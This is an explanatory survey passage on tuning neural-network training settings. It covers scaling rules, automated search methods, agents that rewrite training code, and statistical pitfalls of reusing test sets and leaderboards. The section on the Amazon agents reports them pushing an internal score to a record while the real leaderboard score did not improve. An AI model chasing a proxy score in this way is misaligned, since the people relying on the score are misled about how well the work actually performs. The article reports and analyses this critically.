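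In AdamW, the updates lengthen the weight vector and weight decay shortens it until the two effects balance. Before they balance, the effective rate is proportional to the learning rate. Afterwards, it is proportional to the square root of the learning rate, so halving the effective rate means dividing the learning rate by four. Reaching the balance takes about 1/(2 × learning rate × weight decay) steps. With a learning rate of 0.000015 and a weight decay of 0.1, that is about 330,000 steps, more than the 200,000 in the longest runs. Longer training favours lower learning rates, which keep the weights out of balance for more of the run. The best learning rate therefore falls more slowly with training length than short runs suggest.

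If this explanation is right, a line fitted to the effective rate should stay straighter. The researchers tested this by predicting the rate for the 707-million-weight model on 100 billion tokens from shorter runs of the same model. The table shows how much extra training the model would need to make up for the prediction error.

| Cost of the search, compared with searching at full length | Line fitted to the learning rate | Line fitted to the effective rate |
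|---|---|---|
| 13% | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| 21% | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| 38% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

In the case that used the least compute, the line was fitted to runs on 5 and 8 billion tokens and extrapolated to a run more than 12 times longer. The prediction is impressive, but the table covers only one target and the models are small by current standards. With a wide enough range of runs, the ordinary fit did nearly as well. In further tests on a 64-million-weight model, the researchers used AdamH, a version of Adam that controls the effective rate directly, and again found a nearly straight line.

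### Training length, batch size and weight decay

The derivation of μP doesn't account for the length of training. *Optimistic Dual Averaging Unifies Modern Optimizers* (2026) points out that researchers usually demonstrate μP with a fixed training length, whereas developers tend to train larger models on more text. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), settings from a model with 38 million active weights, trained on one billion tokens, carried over to longer training, giving stable runs and competitive losses. The researchers report that lowering the learning rate towards the end still improved the result.

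Measurements of how the best learning rate falls as the amount of training text grows agree fairly well. Johan Bjorck and colleagues fitted an exponent of −0.32 in 2025, close to the −0.35 of Zhou and colleagues. Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, used −1/3. With a hundred times more text, these exponents give a best learning rate between 20% and 23% of the original.

Apte's procedure combines μP with such a rule. He trained mixture-of-experts models of widths 128, 256 and 512 for 5,000 steps and found that a base rate of 0.02 was at or near the best for all three. His largest model, with a width of 1,024, trained for 376,000 steps, about 75 times as long. He therefore divided the base rate by the cube root of 75, about 4.2, to get 0.0048, and used μP's rules to adjust for the greater width.

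Weight decay and batch size need to change too. In the earlier AdamW example, the learning rate times the weight decay was 1/20,000, which makes a weight roughly an average of its last 20,000 updates. Shane Bergsma and colleagues expressed this memory as a fraction of the whole run:

batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × training tokens)

Here the batch size is also in tokens. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) reports that the best fraction for AdamW falls as the number of tokens per weight to the power −0.52, and *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) gives the exponent as −0.527. For a given model and amount of text, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps, so the product of learning rate and weight decay has to double to keep the fraction the same.

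*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* combines this rule with Bjorck's. Under the combined rule, tripling the text at a fixed batch size lowers the learning rate by 30% and the weight decay by 16%. The paper acknowledges that it has not established the combination as the best rule, even for its own models.

Developers don't always follow these rules. Apte lists three large open models, GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that all used a weight decay of about 0.1, though their sizes range from 355 billion to 1.6 trillion weights. Apte used the same value and proposed reducing weight decay as the learning rate falls during training. With this change, Muon reached the same loss in 29% fewer steps on his largest model. But *Optimistic Dual Averaging Unifies Modern Optimizers* reports that Muon's best weight decay gets smaller in longer runs, and Apte's runs were very long for the size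 of his models. Some of the gain may therefore come from the baseline's weight decay being too strong.

Kalra and Barkeshli found that weight decay affects the quality of the prediction. With a fixed number of steps, it made the loss easier to predict but raised the final loss. When the amount of text grew with the model, at 20 tokens per weight, weight decay no longer worsened the final loss, but the harm from errors in the predicted learning rate stopped shrinking as models got wider. They leave open how weight decay should scale in that case.

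### Transfer to deeper networks

A network can also grow by adding layers, which μP's width argument doesn't cover. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, Hou, Graham and Yurtsever (2026) chose a learning rate on a small 12-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR. They then used μP to set the rates for four larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, and compared these networks with ones tuned on ImageNet itself.

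| Network | μP, no search on ImageNet | Tuned on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| ViT-B | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| Swin-T | 79.4% | 80.4% |
| Swin-B | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The first three networks are about as deep as the small classifier, but Swin-B has 18 blocks in one of its four stages. Its accuracy stalled midway through training and recovered as the learning rate came down, which suggests that the steps were too large for that stage. The test was demanding because it changed the data set, and μP's inventors had warned that settings may not carry over to another one. Each result also comes from one random seed. But the data set changed for all four networks, and only Swin-B, the deepest, lost much more than a point of accuracy.

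Hou and colleagues' own method keeps the length of certain weights fixed and sets their learning rates by a rule based on each layer's shape. It reached 82.2% on Swin-B without any search on ImageNet. But on CIFAR, the rule greatly reduced accuracy in networks of width 512 or more until the researchers halved its constant.

Several groups have proposed different corrections for depth. *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) derived a learning rate that falls as depth to the power −3/2, and experiments on several kinds of network supported it. Under this rule, tripling the depth would cut the rate to 19% of its original value. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), the best rate for models trained with MuonH only halved, from 0.016 to 0.008, when the models grew from 8 to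 24 layers and proportionally wider. With a depth correction, the best rate stayed between 0.014 and 0.016.

In *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026), GPT-2 models of very different depths had nearly the same best learning rate, although AdamW became unstable in the deeper models at the rate that suited the shallow ones. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), the best rate did not need correcting for depth, and applying a depth correction to the hidden layers' learning rate made it drift. The right rule seems to depend on the architecture and the optimizer, so a builder who changes either has to check it again.

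### Derived rules and measured constants

Some of this knowledge is mathematical and required no experiment. Counting the terms in a sum shows why a hidden layer needs smaller steps as it widens and why an embedding does not. But the count doesn't show that 0.001 was a good learning rate at width 512. Someone has to find that by trial and error on the small network, and again for a new architecture. The exponents for training length come from measurements, and nobody has derived them from the algorithm. Their agreement across several studies is a good reason to use them for similar models, but the work of Yang and colleagues shows that a fitted line can bend just beyond the runs used to fit it.

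The largest model in these comparisons has 12 billion weights, and Kimi K2 has more than 80 times as many. A developer working at that size can check a prediction at an intermediate size, where a small search is still practical, and can hope that a broad range of settings will work almost equally well, as Jeha and colleagues found. From a single full-size run, the developer can tell if the learning rate is far too high, because the loss will rise or become unstable, but can't tell if it is somewhat too low without a second run to compare.

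## Searching for settings automatically

When a builder cannot derive a good setting or predict it from smaller runs, a program can search for one. A person lists the settings, gives each a range and picks a score, such as the validation loss. The program then selects which combination to try next.

### Grid search and random search

*Grid search* tries every combination of a few values for each setting, as Hsu and colleagues did with their 110 pairs of C and γ. In *Sample complexity of data-driven tuning of model hyperparameters in neural networks*, Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma (2025) write that the vast majority of practitioners still use grid search, although Hasebrook and colleagues found hand-tuning more common.

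*Random search* draws the value of each setting at random from its range. It does better than a grid when only some of the settings matter. Suppose the learning rate matters a lot and the weight decay hardly at all. A three-by-three grid tests only three learning rates in nine runs, while nine random draws test nine. The builder doesn't need to know beforehand which setting matters more.

Random search also comes with a simple guarantee. Rank all the combinations in the range from best to worst. Each draw has a 5% chance of landing in the best 5%, so it misses with probability 0.95, and 60 independent draws all miss with probability 0.95^60, or about 0.046. The chance of at least one hit is

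1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.954

The calculation is the same for two settings or for fourteen, and it assumes nothing about how the loss depends on them.

But it only concerns rank. The "best 5%" means the best 5% of the range the builder chose, and every combination in that range may be poor. If 99 combinations in 100 make training diverge, then four fifths of the best 5% diverge too, and 60 draws have only a 45% chance of including one that works. Good combinations can easily be that rare or rarer. If each of six settings has to fall in the right fifth of its range, only one combination in 15,625 works. Finding one in the best 0.1% instead of the best 5%, with the same confidence, takes about 3,000 draws.

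*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) gave nine search methods 24 hours each to tune a small language model, with five minutes of training per trial. Most of the methods chose values for the same 14 settings. Random search got through 568 trials on average, though more than half of them ran out of memory. That many trials gives a 99.7% chance of trying at least one combination in the best 1% of the range, but random search lowered the validation loss only from about 0.991 bits per byte of text to 0.987. A method that learned from its earlier trials reached 0.977 in 317 trials, nearly four times the improvement.

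### Bayesian optimization

Grid and random search ignore the results they have already collected. *Bayesian optimization* uses them to choose the next trial:

1. Train with a few random combinations and record the losses.
2. Fit a cheap statistical model, the *surrogate*, that predicts the loss of any untried combination and how uncertain that prediction is.
3. Score the untried combinations with an *acquisition function*, which weighs a good prediction against a large uncertainty.
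4. Train with the highest-scoring combination, add the result to the records and go back to step 2.

A common acquisition function is the expected improvement, the average of max(best loss so far − new loss, 0) over the surrogate's uncertainty. Suppose the best loss so far is 3.00. The surrogate predicts 2.98 for combination A, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and 3.05 for B, with a standard deviation of 0.15. If the uncertainty is bell-shaped, the expected improvement is 0.020 for A and 0.038 for B. The program tries B, even though its predicted loss is worse, because B might be much better than anything so far and a bad result would waste only one run.

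The method that reached 0.977, called TPE, is a variant. It estimates where good and bad trials tend to lie, then proposes settings far more typical of the good ones. Another method in the comparison, CMA-ES, draws combinations of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, which it repeatedly shifts and reshapes towards those that did best.

All of these methods rely on nearby settings giving similar results. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Provably Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function*, argue that this can fail for complex models, whose performance may change abruptly when a setting changes. Bayesian optimization also has its own settings that someone has to choose, including the acquisition function, the kernel that defines which combinations count as similar, and the kernel's width.

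### Stopping poor runs early

*Successive halving* saves computing time by stopping bad runs early. For example, a builder starts 64 runs with different settings, trains each for one hour and drops the worse half. The remaining 32 train until each has reached two hours, and the builder again drops the worse half. The builder keeps doubling the training time and halving the number of runs until a single run has trained for 64 hours. The whole search takes 256 hours of training, as much as four complete runs, whereas completing all 64 would take 4,096 hours.

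The best combination survives only if it is in the better half at every check, and early results can mislead, as the crossing loss curves in the optimizer comparisons showed. A combination that starts slowly but ends best would be dropped after the first hour. *Hyperband* reduces this risk by repeating the procedure with different numbers of starting combinations, from many short runs to a few long ones, so that some combinations train longer before the first check. This takes more computation.

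### Learning settings from many tasks

Each of these searches finds settings for one task. A company that trains a classifier for each customer would like settings that work for new customers without another search. *A PAC Approach to Application-Specific Algorithm Selection* (Gupta and Roughgarden, 2015) treats this as a learning problem in which each example is a whole task. This approach is now called *data-driven algorithm design*.

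Let *x* be one task, such as a data set already divided into training and validation data, and let 𝒟 be the unknown source of the tasks in this application. Write ℓ_α(x) for the validation loss after training on *x* with settings α. The builder collects N tasks and picks the settings α̂ with the lowest average loss on them. If B limits the size of the loss, the theorem requires

N ≥ constant × (B²/ε²) × (Pdim + ln(1/δ))

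With that many tasks, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

average loss of α̂ over 𝒟 ≤ lowest average loss that any settings achieve over 𝒟 + ε

In words, settings that did best on enough past tasks will, on average, do almost as well as possible on future tasks from the same source. The first formula resembles the PAC formula for the number of training examples, with the pseudo-dimension, Pdim, in place of ln|H|.

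The pseudo-dimension measures how many different patterns of results the settings can produce. If each of N tasks has a pass mark, there are 2^N possible patterns of pass and fail. Pdim is the largest N for which there are tasks and pass marks such that varying α can produce every pattern. Suppose there is only one setting, and the loss on each task jumps at most 1,000 times as the setting increases, staying constant between jumps. N tasks then have at most 1,000N jumps in total, which divide the setting's range into at most 1,000N + 1 intervals. No result changes within an interval, so there are at most 1,000N + 1 patterns. For N = 14 that is 14,001, fewer than the 16,384 required, so Pdim is at most 13. With a million jumps per task, the limit rises only to 24.

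A loss that varies wildly with a setting can therefore still be learnable. *How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues, 2021) generalizes this kind of counting into a theorem that covers any algorithm whose performance on each task divides into well-behaved pieces as the settings vary. Examples include programs that align DNA sequences and solvers for integer programs (optimization problems with whole-number answers). These solvers can have more than a hundred settings. The theorem bounds the gap between past and future performance for every choice of settings at once, so it holds whether a person or a program did the tuning.

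The number of tasks needed can still be large. For a fixed list of settings, the earlier PAC formula applies directly, with each task counting as one example. For Hsu's 110 pairs, a builder would need about 1,700 tasks and 185,000 trainings to have 95% confidence that the average error measured for every pair is within five percentage points of its true average.

### Several settings at once, and what the theorems assume

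Neural networks are harder to analyse because a setting affects the loss through the weights that training finds. In their 2025 paper, Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma gave the first such guarantees for neural networks, but only for one setting at a time, such as a number that blends two versions of the network's nonlinear operation.

Du, Huang and Sharma (2025) analyse a simpler case in *Tuning Algorithmic and Architectural Hyperparameters in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning with Provable Guarantees*. The algorithms they study spread a few known labels through a network of similar data points. In one of them, the setting controls how much weight agreement between neighbours gets relative to agreement with the original labels. Du and colleagues prove that the pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to log *n* for data sets of up to *n* points.

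Le and colleagues extended the theory to several settings, and to the usual practice of training on one part of the data and judging on another. With *p* settings and *d* weights, their bound on the pseudo-dimension is of the order

p d² log M + p² d² log Δ

Here M grows with the number of pieces that make up the loss, and Δ is the highest power in the formulas for those pieces. In August 2026, *Tight Bounds for Data-driven Multiple Hyper-parameter Tuning with Structured Loss Function* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) removed one factor of *p* from the second term. It also proved lower bounds that nearly match the upper ones for the easier case where the builder judges settings by the training loss, so there is little room for improvement without further assumptions.

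The factor *d*² makes the general bound useless for large networks. With one setting and a million weights, *d*² is already a trillion, and N is the number of whole tasks. Le and colleagues get much smaller bounds for simple models such as ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, where an explicit formula gives the best weights for each setting.

The theorems also leave out much of what builders tune. They assume that the loss is made of polynomial pieces or something close to them, which excludes logarithms and therefore the usual loss for classifiers. Le and colleagues list extending the theorems to cover these cases as future work. The network theorems compare settings by the best, or nearly best, weights that each one allows. A learning rate affects whether training reaches those weights, so it has no role in the comparison. Balcan, Nguyen and Sharma say they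 are not configuring the training algorithm, and Du and colleagues exclude learning rates.

For a company with a steady supply of similar tasks, data-driven design closes part of the gap between theory and practice. One large search replaces many small ones, and the settings it finds provably carry over to similar tasks, at least on average. They may still suit some tasks poorly, since the best settings for individual tasks can differ widely, as they did for Hsu's data sets. For a developer training one very large model, N is 1, so the guarantee is not useful.

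Even the company still has to search for settings, now over all N tasks, because the theorem describes the best settings without finding them. The builder's question also changes from whether the settings suit one data set to whether the next task will come from the same source as the earlier ones. The theorem assumes that it will. If customers start sending a different kind of data, the guarantee no longer holds, and the builder finds this out by testing.

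### AI agents that edit the training code

The search methods above can only change settings that someone has listed, but an AI agent can rewrite the training code itself. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published *autoresearch*, a small system that does this. Its agent edits a small language model's training code and keeps or reverts each change, like the agents described in the introduction. According to VentureBeat, each trial typically lasts five minutes, and one overnight run completed 126 experiments.

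*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) describes a longer run in which the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. Together, the changes also sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, claimed a 19% gain from 37 experiments on one of his company's models. The experimenters reported both results themselves, and Kahn mentions no independent repetition.

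Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered *AutoML*, the automatic search methods that companies had used for years. Karpathy answered that older methods of searching for network designs were far weaker, because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from earlier experiments and can look things up on the internet.

The experiment by Ferreira and colleagues is directly relevant to this dispute because they tuned the model from autoresearch. Some of their agents could edit any of the code, while others could only choose values for the 14 settings. The table gives averages over three runs of each method, and lower losses are better.

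| Method | What it could change | Best loss, bits per byte | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES combined with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 17% |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 11% |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 | 16% |
| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 12% |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 56% |
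| Agent using Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 1% |

Karpathy is right that the freedom to edit code matters. With the same language model, Qwen3.5-27B, the agent that could edit code improved the loss far more than the one restricted to 14 settings, which stayed close to its starting point. But TPE, a 2011 method that has no knowledge of language models, did as well as the best code-editing agent. Ferreira and colleagues say that the agent using Opus 4.6 still fell short of TPE, but the difference is 0.0002, and repeated runs of either method varied by about ten times as much, so three runs are too few to show which is better. The comparison also leaves out the time the agents spent thinking, and it used models from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

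The best result came from combining CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposed settings for every trial. On 30% of trials, the language model received that proposal, the distribution CMA-ES was sampling from and the recent results, and it could substitute its own proposal, which it nearly always did. Even a language model with only 0.8 billion weights reduced the loss to 0.9766 this way. Ferreira and colleagues think the two complement each other because the language model contributes knowledge of what usually works in training, while CMA-ES keeps better track of earlier trials.

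### Agents on larger models

An agent loses little when a five-minute trial fails, but trials on large models take much more compute. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) tries to address this by training an agent on small experiments and then having it configure large ones, much as developers extrapolate from small models with fitted curves or μP.

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) let agents run the expensive experiments themselves. For a public competition in solving logic puzzles, the agents worked on the *post-training* of a language model with 30 billion weights, which is the further training that follows the initial training. The work took four rounds over several weeks. In each round, eight identical agents started from the same training code. One reran the baseline to measure the noise, and each of the other seven explored a different kind of change, for example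 to the data mixture or the learning-rate schedule. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the search plan for the next round.

The final model scored 0.86 on the competition's public leaderboard, which placed it eighth among roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026. The best human entry had 0.87. The same system also post-trained models with 120 and 550 billion weights, but Shi and colleagues had no human results for comparison and claim only that the process ran to the end.

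### Less human labour, but as much trial and error

These agents do work that people used to do, but they also rely on trial and error. In Karpathy's two-day run, the agent ran about 35 experiments for each improvement it found. It had no theorem to predict which change would help, so it had to train the model to find out. Automation means each trial takes less human time, which encourages builders to run more of them.

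People still do some of the work themselves. Ferreira and colleagues extracted the list of 14 settings from the code automatically, but they set the ranges by hand. At Amazon, people wrote and checked the training code that every agent started from, along with rules that the agents could not change. The team also designed the system itself by trial and error. They first tried specialized agents, one for data and another for training, which passed work to each other, and they redesigned the system when that failed.

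Someone also has to choose the score. Karpathy claims that agents can work on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate", which leaves out qualities that can't be measured efficiently. An agent improves the score it is given, whether or not that score still measures what its designers want. In the later rounds at Amazon, the agents raised their internal score to a record 0.93 to 0.94, but the leaderboard score stayed between 0.84 and 0.85. The internal gain came largely from equation puzzles, where accuracy rose from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82.

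The planning agent identified the mismatch and began to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues present this as a discovery by the system. The correction was useful, but it was possible only because the agents could see the leaderboard after every round and their fixed rules gave it priority over the internal score. The final 0.86 therefore comes from the same leaderboard that the agents had used to make their choices.

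## What repeated testing does to a test result

Builders who tune by trial and error often report a score from the same test that guided their choices, as the Amazon team did with its leaderboard. Every test is a finite sample, so a score combines a model's true accuracy with some luck. Keeping the candidate with the highest score favours lucky ones, so the winner's score is too high on average. *Holdout data* are data that builders keep out of training, including validation and test data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) warns that reusing test data, at least on the face of it, "invalidates the statistical guarantees of the holdout method".

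### The best of 1,000 equal configurations

Suppose a builder tries 1,000 configurations, or combinations of settings, and each produces a model whose true accuracy is exactly 90%. The builder scores every model on 2,000 items, and the scores vary independently. The standard deviation of each score is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0067

or 0.67 percentage points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 1,000 lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, at about 92.2%. The winner looks 2.2 points better than it is. On 2,000 fresh items, it would average 90%, like all the others.

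| Configurations tried | Expected best score, 2,000 items | Expected best score, 20,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 90.3% |
| 100 | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 92.2% | 90.7% |
| 10,000 | 92.6% | 90.8% |

The scores are rarely independent. Models trained on the same data tend to get the same items wrong, so an easy test raises all their scores and doesn't help one beat another. If the 1,000 scores have a correlation of 0.9, the expected best score on 2,000 items falls from 92.2% to 90.7%. Configurations also differ in true accuracy. If those differences are much larger than 0.67 points, most of the winner's lead is real.

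The union bound, the step in the PAC proof that adds up separate chances of failure, also limits the damage for any list of *k* candidates:

P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k e^(−2nε²)

With 2,000 test items and 95% confidence, the margin of error is 3.0 points for one candidate and 5.1 points if it must hold for 1,000 candidates at once. Bringing the margin for 1,000 candidates back to 3.0 points takes about 5,700 items, which is less than three times as many.

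But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) points out that this bound holds only if the candidates are fixed independently of the test data. Grid search and random search meet that condition, but hand-tuning and Bayesian optimization don't, because they use earlier scores to choose the next configuration.

### When each trial depends on the last score

Using earlier scores to decide what to test next is called *adaptive reuse*. The union bound must then cover every candidate the builder might have tried after every possible series of scores. A score on 2,000 items can take 2,001 values, so there are up to 2,001 possible second candidates and about four million possible third ones. After 1,000 trials, the bound's margin of error is more than 100 percentage points, which is too wide to rule out any accuracy.

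Blum and Hardt describe an attack that exploits repeated testing. A competitor submits random yes-or-no answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and combines them by majority vote. In their simulation, the leaderboard used 4,000 hidden labels. The kept submissions beat chance on those labels by about 0.6 percentage points on average, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, 1,000 submissions are enough for the vote to score about 61% on the leaderboard. It still scores 50% on any other data, because the competitor has learned only about the leaderboard's labels.

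An honest analyst can make the same mistake with a routine that looks careful. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label. Because the labels were random, any classifier's expected accuracy on new data was 50%. The simulated analyst looked for features that correlated with the label in the training data and kept only those that showed the same correlation in the holdout data. A classifier that combined the best 500 scored over 63% on both sets. The holdout score was too high because the analyst had used the holdout data to choose features, and so had kept some that matched its labels by chance.

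### Two ways to reuse a test set

Dwork and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout data. It checks each of the analyst's models as follows.

1. It computes the model's average score on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close.
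3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The noise makes each answer depend very little on any single holdout item, a property known as differential privacy. Later models therefore can't adapt much to the quirks of those items. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the number of holdout items, as long as few of the models overfit the training data.

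The theorem's constants are too large for everyday use. If an analyst asks 1,000 questions with a budget of ten and wants every answer within ten percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 17 million holdout items. In the experiment with random labels, Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 items and a threshold of four points, which is lower than the proof allows. Thresholdout still prevented the overfitting, but the theorem did not guarantee this, and the analyst also has to choose Thresholdout's settings.

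Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where competitors mainly need to know their best score so far. It shows a new score only if a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With a margin of five points, the score can improve only about 20 times, however many models the competitor submits. The union bound therefore has to cover far fewer possible histories.

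The Ladder's error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but the guarantee still requires a lot of data. For 1,000 submissions and a five-point margin, it requires about 50,000 items to keep the displayed best score within ten points of the truth. Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets the margin automatically with a significance test, though they call their use of that test "primarily heuristic".

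In their simulation of the attack, the automatic version showed only a small bias. They also replayed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, and the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. That contest had little overfitting, so the replay shows that the Ladder does no harm, but not that it reduces overfitting.

The Ladder gives less protection against competitors with several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

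Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why ordinary reuse of holdout data often does little harm. An analyst who uses the data only to check whether a new version clearly beats the old one is in effect following the Ladder's rule. Incremental testing in Google's tuning playbook comes close to this rule if the builder accepts only gains larger than the scatter between runs. A builder who studies the exact scores of rejected versions loses some of that protection.

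### What happened when researchers rebuilt famous test sets

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same public test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new versions of both to find out how much of the progress was overfitting. They took pictures from the same sources and followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they rebuilt the validation set, which most researchers had used for both tuning and testing.

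Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

| Data set | Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features, an older method | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet | Best model on the original test | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet | AlexNet, an early deep network | 56.5% | 44.0% |

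Recht and colleagues distinguished three possible causes: chance, adaptive overfitting to the old test, and a difference between the old and new pictures. They ruled out chance because it would explain a gap of only about one point.

The newest models tended to lose less accuracy on the new tests than older ones did. If adaptive overfitting were the main cause of the drop, they should have lost the most, because they came from the most rounds of tuning. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder.

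Another experiment with ImageNet supported this. The original project had paid online workers to pick the pictures that showed a given object. Recht and colleagues repeated the procedure and recorded each picture's *selection frequency*, the share of workers who picked it. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidate pictures.

| How they chose the pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
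|---|---|---|
| To match the original set's frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At random from those with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The most frequently selected | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets had correct labels, but accuracy differed by about 14 points between the hardest and the easiest. A decade of tuning on a test set of 50,000 pictures could not plausibly have added that much by luck.

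The matching procedure was also subject to selection bias. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) points out that a group of workers gives only a noisy estimate of a picture's selection frequency. For example, if 60% of all workers would pick a picture, there is still about a 17% chance that at least eight out of ten will pick it. If the pool contains many such pictures, some that seem to match a clear original will be harder than their measured frequency suggests. The same bias inflates the best of 1,000 scores, and here it supports the view that the new test was harder.

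The study by Recht and colleagues can't rule out every kind of overfitting. They acknowledge that tuning might have raised all models' scores by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged. Checking this would require new data from exactly the same source as the old test data.

### Overfitting in Kaggle contests

Kaggle randomly divides each contest's test set into a public part, which supplies the leaderboard scores during the contest, and a private part, which decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

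The study found little overfitting. Of the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the one with the most submissions received 35,247 and had about 249,000 public test items. The worst-case bound for adaptive reuse would allow an error of about 90 percentage points in that contest, but the public and private scores almost coincided. Five of the 34 had unusually large gaps between the two scores. In four of these, the test set was either very small or came from only seven people, and the fifth had a non-random split.

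Roelofs and colleagues found some mild overfitting when they looked more closely at the four accuracy contests with the most submissions. In one of them, the public scores of the top tenth of submissions were about one point too high. Gaps too large to be due to chance were also more common among the top submissions than among teams' first submissions. The researchers tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test items to protect against adaptive overfitting.

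These results surprised experienced researchers. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) discusses them under the heading "Surprisingly, Overfitting Was Not the Main Issue".

Overfitting is also limited in automatic searches. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no overfitting to the validation data in about 60% of runs. The other 40% or so had some, so a final check on untouched data is worthwhile.

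Recht and colleagues suggest another reason for the small effects besides the Ladder. Builders test only the models that their usual training methods produce, and these may be too similar for one to beat the others by luck. Kaggle's rules may also help, because competitors win on the private data and so have little reason to chase lucky scores on the public data. A company that can advertise its public score as the final result has more reason to do so.

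### Hidden variants on public leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the site let some companies test several versions privately and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good and their scores varied independently, the highest score would be about two standard errors too high on average. Real variants may differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead may be a true improvement, but the published score doesn't show how much.

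Singh and colleagues also found unequal access to data from the site. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) received less than a third in total. In a controlled experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model that learns the style of a test this way does get better at that test, unlike a variant that scored well by luck, but the improvement may not carry over to other uses.

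Several members of the team disclose that they worked at Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard. The team recommends that the site publish every score and set a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time.

Outsiders usually can't correct a score for hidden variants because they don't know how many were tested. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) instead calculate how many hidden variants there could be before a published lead stops being statistically significant. That number depends on how similar the variants are. In their examples, 27 related variants have the same effect on the required lead as 5 to 19 independent ones.

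They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a different ranking that uses fixed questions. Of 394 claims that one model beats the model ranked just below it, 391 were not significant even assuming no hidden variants. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. One of the remaining three claims would no longer be significant if the provider had privately tested as few as three variants. A lead that isn't significant is a poor reason to choose one model over another, though it doesn't prove that the two are equal.

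Similarity is hard to measure, even for public models. In one family of related models, the correlation was 0.90 across all questions but only 0.46 for the score used in the ranking. That score gave two tests equal weight, and 91% of its random variation came from the smaller test, GSM8K, which has 1,319 school mathematics problems. In the earlier example with 1,000 configurations, using a correlation of 0.46 instead of 0.90 would raise the expected best score from 90.7% to 91.6%. The correlation also depends on what Yang and Chen treat as random. It rose to 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects in the larger test, MMLU, instead of single questions.

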